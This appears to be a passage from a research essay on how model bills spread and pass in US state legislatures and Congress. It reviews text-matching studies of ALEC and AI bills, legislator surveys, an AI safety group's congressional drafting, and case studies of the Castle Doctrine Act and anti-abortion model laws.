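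The national share of bills that pass is harder to establish. Quorum's *State Legislatures Are More Productive Than Congress* gives averages of 19.3 percent for state senate bills and 13.3 percent for state house bills, and 24 percent for all state bills in the first half of 2016. FiscalNote (2024), which like Quorum sells legislative data, reported a state average of 26 percent for 2024. Part of the variation comes from the method of averaging. Van Erven's (2026) *2026 State Session Recap Report* gives a median of 19.5 percent across the states and the District of Columbia for the latest sessions, up to August 2026. Pooling all the bills in its tables gives only about 16 percent, because some places with the most bills, such as New Jersey and Massachusetts, pass very few. Several legislatures were also still in session.

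| Bills | Share that became law |
|---|---|
| Copies of 169 ALEC models, 2011–2012 | 8 or 9% |
| Congress, 2011–2012 | under 2% |
| Kansas, all live bills, 2012 | 25% |
| All states, first half of 2016 | 24% |
| All states and D.C., latest sessions to August 2026, pooled | 16% |

By any of these state figures, Jackman's ALEC copies became law less often than the average state bill, perhaps half as often. The mix of states doesn't explain the gap. Six states (West Virginia, Oklahoma, Mississippi, Arizona, Kansas and Montana) account for 50 of her 132 bills. If those 50 had passed at the rates van Erven gives for the same states, about 12 would have become law, but Jackman's table lists five. This is a rough check, since the rates are some fifteen years newer than the bills.

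The subject of immigration does not explain why the most popular model bill so rarely passed. Jackman's table lists introductions of the No Sanctuary Cities for Illegal Immigrants Act in 23 states, and only Alabama passed it. State legislators introduced 2,590 immigration bills and resolutions in 2011 and 2012 and adopted 573, or 22 percent, according to a count quoted by beSpacific. That count includes resolutions, which are easier to pass than laws, but this probably does not account for all of the difference.

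The average for all state bills isn't an ideal benchmark either, because it includes budgets, technical corrections and other business that a legislature has to finish. In Kansas, committees had introduced 276 of the 295 bills that became law, and individual legislators only 19. A bill that one member files on behalf of an outside group should be compared with other members' bills on disputed subjects, and ALEC's 9 percent might look respectable in that comparison. The average also includes bills that cannot pass. Reinvent Albany's *One in Nine Bills Introduced by NYS Legislature Becomes Law* (2025) found that about half the bills in New York's 2023–24 session had been introduced in only one house, so they could not become law, and called them "mainly symbolic".

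The largest count came in 2019 from USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. Reporters collected more than 2,100 model bills from many groups, and the two newspapers compared them with nearly a million bills from 2010 to October 2018. Their program first reduced words to their roots, so "walks" and "walked" both became "walk". It compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, and scored the pair only if they also shared a string of at least six words. The score, out of 100, depended on the length of the longest shared string and the number of shared strings of at least five and ten words. The newspapers counted only bills that scored 80 or more.

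They found at least 10,000 such bills, about 1 percent of those they searched. The Center for Public Integrity reports that more than 2,100 became law, or about 21 percent, which is roughly the rate for ordinary state bills. Copies of ALEC's models passed at about the same rate in this count, more than twice the rate in Jackman's. The most likely reason is that Jackman used a list of the most significant models, compiled by a site that tracks ALEC critically, and those were probably more contentious than the rest of ALEC's library.

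Averages also hide large differences in how well individual model bills do. By the same investigation's count, legislators in at least 32 states introduced ALEC's Asbestos Transparency Act, which makes it harder for people with asbestos diseases to sue companies, and 12 states enacted it. That is a success rate of 38 percent by state. Counting each bill separately would lower the rate wherever a legislature rejected the text more than once, as Colorado did in 2017 and 2018. People can therefore make model bills look more effective by counting states or more harmless by counting bills.

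### Whose wording do states copy?

A match between a model and a law doesn't prove that the legislator worked from the model, since states also copy each other. Jansa and Garrett (2015), in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues*, tried to distinguish these two sources. They collected all the state laws on two subjects for which an interest group had circulated a model: restrictions on insurance coverage for abortion (Americans United for Life) and the use of force in self-defence (ALEC). They calculated the cosine similarity of the texts and linked each state's law to the text it most resembled, whether another state's law or the model. On both subjects, the interest group was the most central point in the network of links. They concluded that legislators had tended to work from the group's model rather than from other states' laws.

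Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law shows how hard it can be to tell whether a legislature copied from ALEC or from another state. Jansa and Garrett scored the law's similarity to ALEC's model at 0.948. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray (2018) later scored it at 0.88 against the Florida law on which ALEC had based its model. The higher score suggests that Oklahoma copied from ALEC, but the two studies may have prepared the texts differently, and the ALEC and Florida texts were so alike that copying either would have produced a high score. Linking a law to its closest match is sensible, but the result is only a best guess about which text the drafter used. Shared mistakes are better evidence. Hansen and colleagues mention a Missouri bill that Governor Jay Nixon vetoed because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model.

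The Oklahoma case also shows that a small edit can matter a lot. The state extended Florida's protection to people who use deadly force at work, which Hansen and colleagues call an extremely important expansion. The edit left most of the text and most of the similarity score unchanged.

They mainly asked why some legislatures copy more than others. They gathered nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that had spread between 1982 and 2014, and scored each state's law from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the closest earlier law from another state. Their statistical model first estimated whether a state would adopt a policy, and then how much wording it would copy if it did. Less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, smaller staffs and lower pay, copied more. The model predicted a score about 21 points lower in California, the most professional, than in New Hampshire, the least.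 With another index of professionalism, the gap was 14 points.

Indiana's law on abandoned infants scored 71 against the Texas law it followed. Indiana kept long passages, loosened the rule about the infant's age and added protection for the identity of the person who leaves the child. A gap of 21 points therefore represents somewhat less rewriting than Indiana did. Spending on staff seemed to explain most of the difference between legislatures, but the result was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues used a method with weaker assumptions, and they treat it as suggestive.

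They also found that states were more likely to adopt a policy if an interest group had written a model bill for it, and that the resulting laws scored about nine points higher for similarity. This is decent evidence that model bills affect the wording of laws. It can't show how often model bills succeed, because all 12 policies in the sample had already spread from state to state, which excluded any model bill that failed everywhere.

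Jansa and Garrett cite research by Mary Kroeger, who found that legislators with more experience and resources were more likely to introduce ALEC's models. Both this and the previous finding can be true, despite their apparent conflict, because well-connected members may be better at finding drafts and legislatures with few staff may be worse at rewriting them.

Linder and colleagues also report that copying differs by party. Among pairs of bills by Republicans in different states, 0.66 percent had alignment scores above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of pairs by Democrats. The gap fits ALEC's reputation, but it could equally reflect Republicans wanting the same policies in every state. Copying is also common on the left. Slides from Data Science for Social Good's *Legislative Influence Detector* (2015) attribute 1,816 bills introduced between 2010 and 2015 to ALEC and 960 to its liberal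 counterpart, the American Legislative and Issue Campaign Exchange.

Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* describes a study by Jansa and Robert Dorrell of state laws on school bullying, youth vaping and organ donation. They compared how much each state had copied with how well its law worked, and found that copying reduced the laws' success by about 12 percent. Jansa still thought a copied law was better than none.

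### Text matching and AI bills

In January 2026, researchers from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union applied these methods to AI. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2026) describes a collection of 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between 2023 and April 2025. The researchers chose the bills by keyword, and roughly 30 percent of them deal with setting up task forces.

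Pham and colleagues searched legislation for language from two model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation, and had openly served as the basis for the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress. They found that this model also shared substantial language with 11 other bills in Congress and in states including Illinois, Massachusetts, New York and Washington. Reporters at Recorded Future News had attributed the other model to Workday, a human resources software company, and had identified six state bills that followed it. By comparing text, Pham and colleagues found a seventh, in Oklahoma.

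In the second case, the computer found only one bill that reporters hadn't. It was more useful in the first, where only one bill's connection was already known. But the 11 matches don't show how the language spread. A state legislator could have copied the Lawyers' Committee's model, the federal bill based on it, or another state's bill. Pham and colleagues don't say how many of the matching bills passed, so their article can't be used to estimate a success rate for model AI bills.

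Van Erven's figures provide some evidence about AI bills in general. In the 15 states that enacted the most laws, only 2.1 percent of enacted bills were mainly about AI, privacy or online platforms, and she infers that in emerging fields introductions run years ahead of enactments. That inference fits poorly with her other numbers. She reports that success rates by subject ranged from 20 to 36 percent, so digital bills in those states must have passed at a rate of at least 20 percent. Their share of new laws was small mainly because relatively few were introduced. Her sample excludes California, and she counts an AI bill about hiring as an employment bill, but nothing in the sample suggests that state AI bills generally have no chance of passing. Bills on frontier AI are a small and unusually contested part of that category, and might do much worse.

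### Drafts that leave no trace

These studies all depend on finding a bill that a legislator introduced. A draft that nobody introduced, such as RAAIA, appears in neither their count of copies nor their count of failures, so it can't lower anyone's estimate of how often model bills succeed.

At least 92 of the 169 models on Jackman's list, or 54 percent, had no matching bill. Her five most popular models account for at least 60 of the 132 bills, and even if each of the other 72 bills matched a different model, 92 models would be left over. Some models were too new, since the list included texts that ALEC approved as late as 2013, and her search would have missed paraphrases. Even so, much of ALEC's library apparently went unused for two years, although the organisation has legislators among its members. Drafts commonly go unused, so this alone is weak evidence about the people who wrote them.

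Models that groups keep private are missing too, though researchers can recover some through leaks. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin, used nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) instead presents a program that finds clusters of similar bills and reconstructs the text they probably came from. The Center for Public Integrity built a tool with a similar purpose, which found common language in about 60,000 bills, according to the Online Journalism Awards. Common language is only a lead for reporters, because legislators also share wording that no interest group wrote.

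The newspapers also couldn't flag bills that reworded an idea, and they estimated that another 10,000 bills below their cut-off of 80 were probably copies. In Wisconsin, the Assembly speaker's office sent the legislature's lawyers a document containing the Goldwater Institute's Campus Free Speech Act and asked them to draft it "as stated". The bill didn't pass, so it would count as a failure in a tally of enactments, but new university rules in the state incorporated its ideas.

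John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp point out in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (2015) that the few bills that become law in Congress also often carry language from other bills, so a sponsor whose bill fails can still get part of it enacted. When a group writes a long draft in the hope that legislators will borrow from it, a borrowed definition may be too short for a text-matching program to detect and may end up in a bill with a different name.

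### Were the drafts "aspirational"?

Once introduced in a state, a near-verbatim copy of a model bill appears about as likely to pass as an ordinary bill, and more than 2,100 such copies became law in eight years. Model bills in general therefore don't fit a defense someone might make of a strict one, that it is merely aspirational and its writers never expected it to pass.

Counts of copied bills record what happened to model texts, while "aspirational" describes what their authors expected, and the two can differ. The Goldwater Institute's Right to Try model, which would let terminally ill patients try drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved, looks far from aspirational by its record, since 41 states and Congress passed versions of it. Yet the 2019 investigation uses it as an example of model bills that amount to little more than "marketing and posturing",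 because an FDA programme was already giving about 1,000 patients a year access to unapproved drugs. Goldwater's chief executive, Victor Riches, said that the point of passing it in so many states was to put pressure on Congress. The reporters learned this from interviews and the history of drug regulation, and could not have learned it by matching text.

Arizona's 2011 voucher law for students with disabilities also borrowed from Goldwater and others. Legislators later extended vouchers to all students, but voters rejected the expansion in 2018. Riches told the reporters that starting small and expanding had been the best approach. Matching the 2011 law to its model would have shown that Goldwater got what it asked for, but not that it hoped for a broader program.

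A draft that nobody introduced might be aspirational, but a group that hoped for a sponsor and never found one would leave the same record. A small chance of passing doesn't show that a bill is aspirational either. According to FiscalNote, Congress enacted 1.1 percent of the bills its members introduced in 2024, and FiscalNote (2025) gives 2.3 percent for the following year. By that standard, nearly every bill in Congress would be aspirational, including many that their sponsors badly want. CAIP could have wanted every clause in RAAIA even while knowing that it would almost certainly fail.

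## Surveys and interviews on why legislators use outside drafts

Text matching can show that a legislator copied a model bill, but not why. Researchers have surveyed legislators and interviewed their staff to find out. The answers affect what readers can infer about a group from its draft, because a group that knows what legislators need can write the draft to suit them.

Many state legislators have little time, pay or staff for legislative work. Hertel-Fernandez (2013), in *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here's why*, counted 17 states where the average legislator works about half-time, earns about $16,000 a year and has one staff member. One Oregon legislator's staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week during the session. In ALEC's early years, one of its directors boasted that to a legislator in Boise with "little more than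 a desk and a phone, we're all there is."

Besides model bills, ALEC provides these legislators with witnesses for hearings, runs conferences that its corporate members often pay for them to attend, and answers research questions (100 to 200 a month in the early 1990s, by its own count). This fits well with a theory of lobbying from Richard Hall, a political scientist, and Alan Deardorff, an economist. They argue that effective lobbyists find legislators who already agree with them and do some of those legislators' work for free, rather than buying votes or converting opponents. If that is right, the heaviest users of model bills should be sympathetic legislators with little other help.

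### Who used ALEC's bills in 1995

In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Hertel-Fernandez tested this with an internal ALEC scorecard from an archive of tobacco industry documents. It listed the 231 state laws from 1995 that ALEC traced to its models. Virginia passed 21 of them, and the median state passed three.

He combined the scorecard with a survey from the same year that asked state legislators to rate, on a five-point scale, how much time they spent on each of eight activities. For each state, he divided the time spent on campaigning, casework and other constituency business by the time spent on studying bills and building support for them. He also recorded what each legislature spent per member, excluding salaries, and whether legislators named businesses or labour unions among their strongest supporters.

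The less time legislators spent on policy, the more ALEC bills they passed. A statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws where legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most. A more ordinary gap between states, one standard deviation, went with a difference of nearly three laws. A gap of the same size in legislative professionalism went with a difference of nearly two laws, while gaps in ideology and in business backing went with about one each. These estimates are rough because they compare only 49 states (Kentucky's legislature didn't meet that year). Even the difference between 14 and two isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

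Hertel-Fernandez also argues that low capacity mattered most where legislators were conservative. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures was eleven laws in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because his model multiplies the effects of capacity and ideology. If a professional legislature passes a quarter as many ALEC bills as an amateur one, the gap is nine laws where the amateur legislature passes 12, and three where it passes four. Conservative states would therefore show a bigger gap even if capacity had the same proportional effect everywhere. He included a term to detect any difference in the proportional effect, and its estimate was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero.

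His scorecard also lists introductions, which fit the theory less well. Legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills in California and 37 in New York, among the highest totals in the country, yet both states were among those that enacted the fewest. Legislators in both states file large numbers of bills of every kind, so the totals don't refute the theory, but they suggest that well-staffed legislatures are better at stopping outside drafts than at keeping them from being filed.

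To see whether the pattern held for individuals, Hertel-Fernandez looked at 1,236 legislators in ten states. He measured reliance on ALEC as the share of the bills each legislator introduced or sponsored in 1995 that matched an ALEC model. The average was about 15 percent but the median only 3 percent, so a minority of heavy users accounted for much of the total. Ideology mattered most. Predicted reliance was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal, while being a Republican added only seven points. About 36 percent of the legislators who weren't Republicans had introduced or sponsored at least one ALEC bill.

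He had no direct measure of each legislator's resources, so he counted how many committees the legislator led as chair or vice-chair, assuming that committee leaders have more staff and expertise. Legislators who led no committee were predicted to rely on ALEC for 17 percent of their bills, compared with 7 percent for those with three or more leadership posts. For the most conservative legislator, the figures were 35 and 10 percent, though the test for an extra effect among conservatives was again not statistically significant.

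Mary Kroeger's finding that better-resourced legislators were more likely to introduce ALEC's models could still be right, since the two studies may measure different things. For example, a committee chair who files 40 bills, three of them from ALEC, would introduce more ALEC bills than a newcomer who files six, one of them from ALEC. But ALEC bills would make up only 7.5 percent of the chair's total, compared with 17 percent of the newcomer's. A chair who files routine bills on behalf of a committee would also lower his ALEC share without using ALEC any less.

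Some legislators might have filed ALEC's bills only to please business, knowing the bills would fail. Hertel-Fernandez checked for this by repeating the analysis with only the bills that became law, and committee leaders still relied on ALEC less. So legislators relied on ALEC for serious lawmaking in at least some of the cases he measured.

### How far one year's data can go

If well-staffed states had already passed ALEC's bills before 1995, they would have had fewer left to pass that year, and their low totals could be mistaken for resistance to ALEC. Hertel-Fernandez raises this problem himself. He replies that ALEC writes new models every year and that the same states kept appearing at the top of its lists. The evidence modestly supports him. The states' 1995 totals had a correlation of 0.43 with their 2009 totals but only 0.21 with their 2008 totals, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship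 and 0 is none.

ALEC also compiled the data. He argues that ALEC had little reason to exaggerate in an internal document, and when he checked ten states, he could match nearly all the listed proposals to real laws. A larger problem is that legislatures with little staff differ from the others in many ways, so a comparison within one year can't show what would happen if one of them hired more people.

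He turns to testimony to fill that gap, and calls the statements of ALEC's own members perhaps the most compelling evidence for his theory. But some of those members were asking for money. Lawrence Pratt, a Virginia legislator, wrote in a 1981 letter that nobody could read more than 1,600 bills in five weeks, and asked donors for $4,000 so that ALEC could hire people to do it. Patrick Hope, a Virginia delegate who co-chaired the state's Progressive Caucus, is a better witness because he had no reason to advertise for ALEC and his story embarrassed his allies. He said in 2013 that members of his own caucus had introduced ALEC bills because they had heard only one side and had no staff to tell them what the bills would do.

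### Do model bills show what business wants?

In *Understaffed state Legislatures can give business the opportunity*, a summary of his research for a general audience, Hertel-Fernandez (2014) wrote that ALEC's models give scholars "a remarkably clear picture of what business wants from government". He reasoned that companies had less need to tailor their bills to public opinion because ALEC had worked with little publicity for most of its history. If he is right, opponents of AI regulation could read CAIP's drafts in the same way.

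He was more careful in the academic article, where he conceded that ALEC's documents don't separate what companies want from what they ask for strategically. Secrecy frees a company from worrying about voters, but a legislator still has to accept the bill. If a drafter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and expects it to be the most the legislator will accept, the draft shows only that its author wants at least that much. A company also has to get its proposal past ALEC's own legislators first.

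His findings suggest that the remark comes closest to being true for conservative legislators with no staff. Such a legislator may be willing to accept more than a company wants, in which case the company can write its ideal bill. She is also unlikely to rewrite the text, so the company gains little by adding provisions to trade away. But ALEC offers the same model to all fifty states, and a reader can't tell from the text which legislators the drafters had in mind.

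Many of these bills also came from particular industries rather than from business as a whole. ALEC's task forces let an industry pursue its own proposals without satisfying every other corporate member. Online education companies, for example, drafted bills that would require public school students to take online courses. Those bills are better evidence of what those companies wanted than of what airlines or banks wanted.

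### Drafting in Congress

CAIP wrote its model bills for Congress, where members have far more help. In *The Origins of Legislation*, Sitaraman (2015) describes this help from experience as senior counsel to Senator Elizabeth Warren. Each member has a personal staff with aides for particular subjects. Each committee has a separate staff, some working for the chair and others for the senior member of the other party. Each chamber also has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan drafters turn requests into legal text.

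Nourse and Schacter's *The Politics of Legislative Drafting* (2002) is an interview-based case study of the Senate Judiciary Committee. It concludes that staff, lobbyists and professional drafters, rather than senators, write the laws. Staff said they were mainly responsible for bill drafts, but that no single process applied to every bill. Ideas came from lobbyists, the White House, newspapers and Sunday-school teachers. Nourse and Schacter recognise that a study of one committee can't establish how the rest of Congress works.

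Gluck and Bressman (2013), in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staff from both parties, both chambers and several committees. According to Sitaraman, the staff estimated that outside groups and policy experts produced 34 percent of first drafts, and the White House and federal agencies another 25 percent. These figures are impressions, and people who draft laws for a living may be reluctant to admit how much of the work lobbyists do. Even so, the staff attributed more than half of all first drafts to people outside Congress. Outside drafting is evidently normal in Congress too, and lack of staff can't be the whole explanation.

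Legislators use outside drafts partly because people outside the legislature often have more expertise. After the 2008 financial crisis, President Obama suggested to Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, that the executive branch should write the first draft of a reform bill because the subject was so complex. Although Frank had a committee staff, he was eager to accept. The Treasury and the White House wrote the draft that became the starting point for the Dodd-Frank Act.

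But a first draft can change a great deal. In their second article, Bressman and Gluck report that nonpartisan professionals, rather than the aides who help members make policy, often take the main role in drafting the text. Sitaraman warns that this finding may exaggerate the importance of the legislative counsel's office, since some of the people surveyed worked there and had good reason to inflate their role. Staff also told Bressman and Gluck that they routinely rewrite bills to change the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what they will cost. One said that "you live and die by the score" in tax and spending programmes.

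A federal bill may also have to satisfy several committees. In 2013, after contaminated drugs from a compounding pharmacy killed 32 people, staff from both parties on the Senate health committee wrote a bill on the subject, posted it for comment and revised it. The committee approved the bill, but it stalled. Staff from the Senate and House negotiated a new version before either chamber voted. If an outside group had written the original, all of those staff would have reviewed its wording.

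Researchers disagree about how well Congress copes with this work. Shobe (2014) argues that over forty years it has built the capacity to research and draft statutes carefully, with hundreds of specialised committee staff and "countless lobbyists" overseeing the process. The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank, reports that members have been hiring people for communications and constituent service instead of aides who research and write legislation. Both could be right, because committees and legislative counsel may draft well while an ordinary member's office has nobody with time to develop a bill. House aides often cover subjects that fall under several committees. An aide who handles AI along with half a dozen other subjects has something in common with the part-time legislator in Oregon, and would be likely to want an outside draft.

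Congressional offices and state legislators need different things from an outside draft. A state legislator with no policy staff may need the whole package, including the argument for the bill and someone to testify for it, and may file the text almost unchanged. A congressional office can get legal wording free from the legislative counsel, but the Senate's Office of the Legislative Counsel does not formulate policy. An outside draft is therefore useful to a congressional office mainly for its policy choices about which agency acts, what it may do and whom the rules cover. Hertel-Fernandez expected lobbying that relies on legislators' lack of resources to be more common in the states than in Washington.

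The exact wording of a model bill for Congress is weaker evidence of a movement's aims than the same wording in a model for the states, because people who draft for Congress can expect professionals to rewrite their text. The decisions in the draft are better evidence, but some of those may be answers to questions that staff asked.

### What AI advocates learned from congressional staff

Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of CAIP met more than 50 congressional staff while the organization was still drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*, a note introducing a conversation with them.

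Green-Lowe later recalled that when CAIP discussed its model legislation, staff often asked which Cabinet department would run the new office it proposed. CAIP had to study how the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security were organised. It also talked to people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that sets technical standards, and learned that the agency had no interest in hosting enforcement work. CAIP settled on a new regulatory office within the Commerce Department because it needed an answer and this one seemed workable, not because it had any special attachment to the department.

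Based on this experience, Green-Lowe advised AI governance researchers to write bills instead of recommending policies. He argued that politicians are too busy to work out the details and will usually move on to something easier. Researchers should write, for example, that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on where certain chips are, rather than that the government "could" make owners of advanced AI chips register their location. He said even a three-page bill would help, and small formatting errors wouldn't matter because the legislative counsel would make the final edits.

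Anyone who followed this advice would write drafts full of details they didn't care much about. It is hard to imagine anyone being set on hiring exactly three agents. Green-Lowe gives a real example. CAIP's co-founder, Thomas Larsen, strongly favoured requiring frontier AI developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but CAIP never satisfactorily worked out what the minimum should be. Any figure in such a bill would have been much less certain than the wish to require insurance.

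Green-Lowe was not a neutral source. He ran an advocacy group that had already written a model bill, and he gave this advice while arguing that donors should move money from research to advocacy. Staff who asked about his proposed office may just have been polite. They also asked after CAIP had a proposal to show them, so they might not have asked for a bill otherwise. His remark about finishing touches probably understates how much professional drafters change. The advice also didn't get CAIP what it most needed, a member of Congress to introduce RAAIA.

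Still, part of his account fits what people with less at stake have said. The congressional staff whom Gluck and Bressman surveyed reported using many outside drafts, and Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators with no stake in AI policy were similarly eager for them. It is quite believable that an advocate who wanted a hearing in Congress would decide to bring a bill.

A bill that names a department doesn't show whether the group behind it had a settled goal or was bargaining, because either kind of group would name one if staff kept asking. This weakens Chilson's argument that bills expose aims which manifestos leave vague. A group's choice of which policies to draft is more informative. Green-Lowe accepted that the AI governance community might reasonably propose five to ten times as many ideas as it writes up, so there is some selection in what gets drafted. The drafters may have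 chosen those ideas because they cared about them most, or because they looked easiest to pass.

The wish to be useful explains a draft's detail much better than its severity. An advocate who cared only about helping congressional offices would write a bill that members could comfortably sponsor, and would have little reason to add a permit rule that might scare them away. The question Green-Lowe remembered was about where to put the new office, and the idea of creating that office came from CAIP.

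## Earlier movements' drafts compared with what they later sought

The AI safety drafts are too recent to compare with what their authors asked for ten years later, but we can make that comparison for older drafts. We chose four American examples because they turned out so differently: ALEC's Castle Doctrine Act, the model laws of two anti-abortion groups, a handgun licensing bill known as Brady II, and the Model Penal Code. Cases picked for contrast can't show how often a draft predicts its authors' later demands. All four are also famous, so people on both sides probably cared more about them than about an ordinary draft. But in each case we can ask what the text required, what its authors said it was, how opponents read it, and what the group did next.

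### The Castle Doctrine Act

ALEC's draft began with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights lobby. Marion Hammer, a former NRA president who lobbied for the group in Florida, confirmed that it had helped draft the state's 2005 self-defence law, according to Media Matters' *Former NRA President* (2012). A reporter who covered the Florida statehouse said that Hammer wrote it. The bill passed 39 to 0 in the Senate and 94 to 20 in the House, according to Florida Senate records.

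A few months later, Hammer presented a model bill based on the new law at ALEC's annual meeting in Grapevine, Texas. A task force adopted it unanimously, according to *NRA Presents ALEC Model Legislation in Grapevine, Texas* (2005), published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA. ALEC's board approved it in September.

Under ALEC's *Castle Doctrine Act*, the law would presume that people reasonably fear death or serious injury when someone unlawfully and forcefully enters their home or occupied vehicle. People attacked anywhere else they had a right to be would no longer have to retreat before using deadly force if they reasonably believed it necessary. Anyone who used force lawfully would be immune from prosecution and civil suits. The name comes from the old idea that a person's home is a castle, but the rule on retreat also applies in places such as a car park. When Florida's governor signed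 the original law, NRA-ILA (2005) led its announcement with break-ins but also reported the end of the duty to retreat.

The presumption of fear requires an unlawful and forcible entry, so an invited guest wouldn't trigger it. Some critics misread this, including the Center for Media and Democracy, a watchdog group. It annotated a copy of the text with the warning that people could shoot anyone who entered their home without permission, and gave the example of a teenage girl whose boyfriend had invited her in as a possible victim.

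Critics were right that Florida's law was part of a larger plan. The Nation's *How ALEC Took Florida’s ‘License to Kill’ Law National* describes a campaign to carry the law to other states, which the NRA had never hidden. Its executive vice president, Wayne LaPierre, called the law the "first step of a multi-state strategy" in an interview with The Washington Post, according to an article that Portside reposted. According to the same article, 29 more states adopted ALEC's language. Kim Haddow, whose organisation challenges some kinds of model legislation, gave the Center for Public Integrity a figure of 20. Such counts depend on how closely a law must match the model to be included, and states could have copied Florida's law directly.

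In February 2012, George Zimmerman, a neighbourhood watchman, shot and killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black 17-year-old, in Florida. The killing drew attention to the state's law and then to ALEC. Walmart, Coca-Cola, McDonald's and many others cut ties with the organisation, and ALEC eliminated the task force responsible for the model, as the Center for Public Integrity reported.

The NRA continued to back such laws. In 2017 it supported a Florida law that made it easier for defendants to claim immunity by shifting the burden of proof to prosecutors at pretrial hearings, and in 2021 it backed laws in Ohio and Arkansas that removed the duty to retreat. ALEC seems not to have taken up the cause again, even after the boycott faded. Its years of silence are better evidence that it never cared much about the provision than its retreat under pressure, which proves little by itself.

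The same text was therefore a good guide to the NRA's aims but a poor one to ALEC's. A reader in 2005 could have had some idea of this, because the NRA had helped draft the Florida law, lobbied for it and announced a national campaign, while ALEC's task force had heard a talk and voted.

### Anti-abortion bills under *Roe*

Americans United for Life (AUL), a nonprofit law firm that opposes abortion, has written model bills for decades. For most of that time, *Roe v. Wade* prevented states from banning abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb. Courts would have blocked a total ban, so AUL wrote smaller restrictions.

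In 2013 Texas passed a law requiring abortion doctors to have admitting privileges at a hospital within 30 miles, and clinics to meet the standards of surgical centres. Half of the state's clinics closed. Louisiana then passed a law on admitting privileges that Justice Stephen Breyer called "almost word-for-word identical" to the one in Texas. The Supreme Court struck down the Texas requirements in 2016 and the Louisiana law in 2020. The news organisation The 19th (2022) reports that Americans United for Life (AUL) had written the model text for both laws and filed briefs to defend them.

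AUL presented such rules as protection for women's health. Someone who read only the text might have concluded that the group wanted only safer clinics. This resembles the take-it-or-leave-it bargain, in which drafters with very different ideals all offer the most that the other side will accept. Here the courts limited how far a bill could go, and a group that wanted only safer clinics might have written much the same bill as one that wanted to end abortion.

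Americans United for Life (AUL) stated its aims openly alongside its model bills. Its guide to state law, *Defending Life 2021* (2021), contains both model legislation and an essay titled "Roe is Teetering–and We Need to Push It Over". In the same volume, AUL's president, Catherine Glenn Foster, proposed that a US president issue an executive order recognising the unborn as persons under the Constitution, with a right to equal protection. This went further than overturning *Roe*, which would let each state decide whether to allow abortion, because Foster's order was meant to protect the unborn in every state.

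The guide reprints, as praise, a Washington Post comment that AUL frames its proposals to be palatable to legislatures and to cause less political backlash. Common Dreams' *Anti-Choice Group Drafting 'Model Legislation' State-by-State to Limit Women's Choice* (2012) correctly described AUL's bills as part of a campaign to undo *Roe*, and AUL would hardly have disagreed. The 19th cites a Politico article by Mary Ziegler, a legal historian, and Robert Tsai, a law professor, who wrote that AUL had deliberately brought cases to chip away at *Roe*, an approach it took from the NAACP's work for civil rights.

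AUL could be strict about wording too. In a 2011 memo, it told states to follow its Pregnant Woman's Protection Act faithfully, after some state bills had strayed from the text and caused an uproar. The model would let a pregnant woman use force against someone she reasonably believes is threatening her unborn child with unlawful force. AUL insisted on exact language because it feared lawsuits and bad publicity, so its strictness doesn't show how far the group wanted to go.

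### The model law of June 2022

On June 15, 2022, nine days before the Supreme Court decided *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the National Right to Life Committee (NRLC), a federation of state anti-abortion groups, published a model law for the states. A leaked draft of the *Dobbs* opinion had already shown a majority ready to overturn *Roe*. In *NRLC Post-Roe Model Abortion Law*, Bopp, Milbank and Maughon (2022) recommended banning all abortions except those needed to prevent the pregnant woman's death.

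Performing an illegal abortion would be a felony of the second most serious grade. People who knowingly helped would face the same penalties, including those who ran websites aimed at pregnant residents that explained how to get one. It would also be a crime to take a pregnant minor for an illegal abortion, intending to hide it from her parents. State attorneys general could prosecute, in case local prosecutors refused to, and relatives could sue. The pregnant woman would face no penalty.

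The National Right to Life Committee (2022) called the draft "a roadmap for the right-to-life movement" in its press release, and Bopp and colleagues wrote that the movement had accepted the same ban, with the same exception, since before 1973. In January 2022, with *Dobbs* pending, the group had also publicly written that it had worked for decades on state laws that would challenge *Roe* as well as protect the unborn.

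Reason (2022) quoted a historian who thought the model law would create a police state. The magazine described model legislation as "just a policy wish list", but added that anti-abortion groups often got their bills enacted and that James Bopp, the NRLC's general counsel, had promised to push this one hard. It also exaggerated the reach of an already severe draft by saying it covered anyone who provides abortion information. The text covers only people who know that someone will or probably will use their information to get an illegal abortion or perform her own, and the memo exempts advocacy by abortion-rights groups as protected speech.

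The NRLC's next steps closely matched the draft. It published a second version on July 4, ten days after *Dobbs* (Bopp, Milbank and Maughon (2022), in *NRLC Post-Roe Model Abortion Law Version 2*). In 2023, Idaho became the first state to make "abortion trafficking" of minors a crime, using the NRLC's wording, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *First State Law to Criminalize Abortion Trafficking May Inspire Others* (2023). Reed Smith's *Idaho poised to become the first state to restrict abortion related travel* found that the original bill followed the model almost verbatim. The state Senate then amended the bill so that information about a health insurance plan wouldn't count as helping someone get an abortion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked Idaho from enforcing the ban on "recruiting" minors but let the bans on harbouring and transporting them stand.

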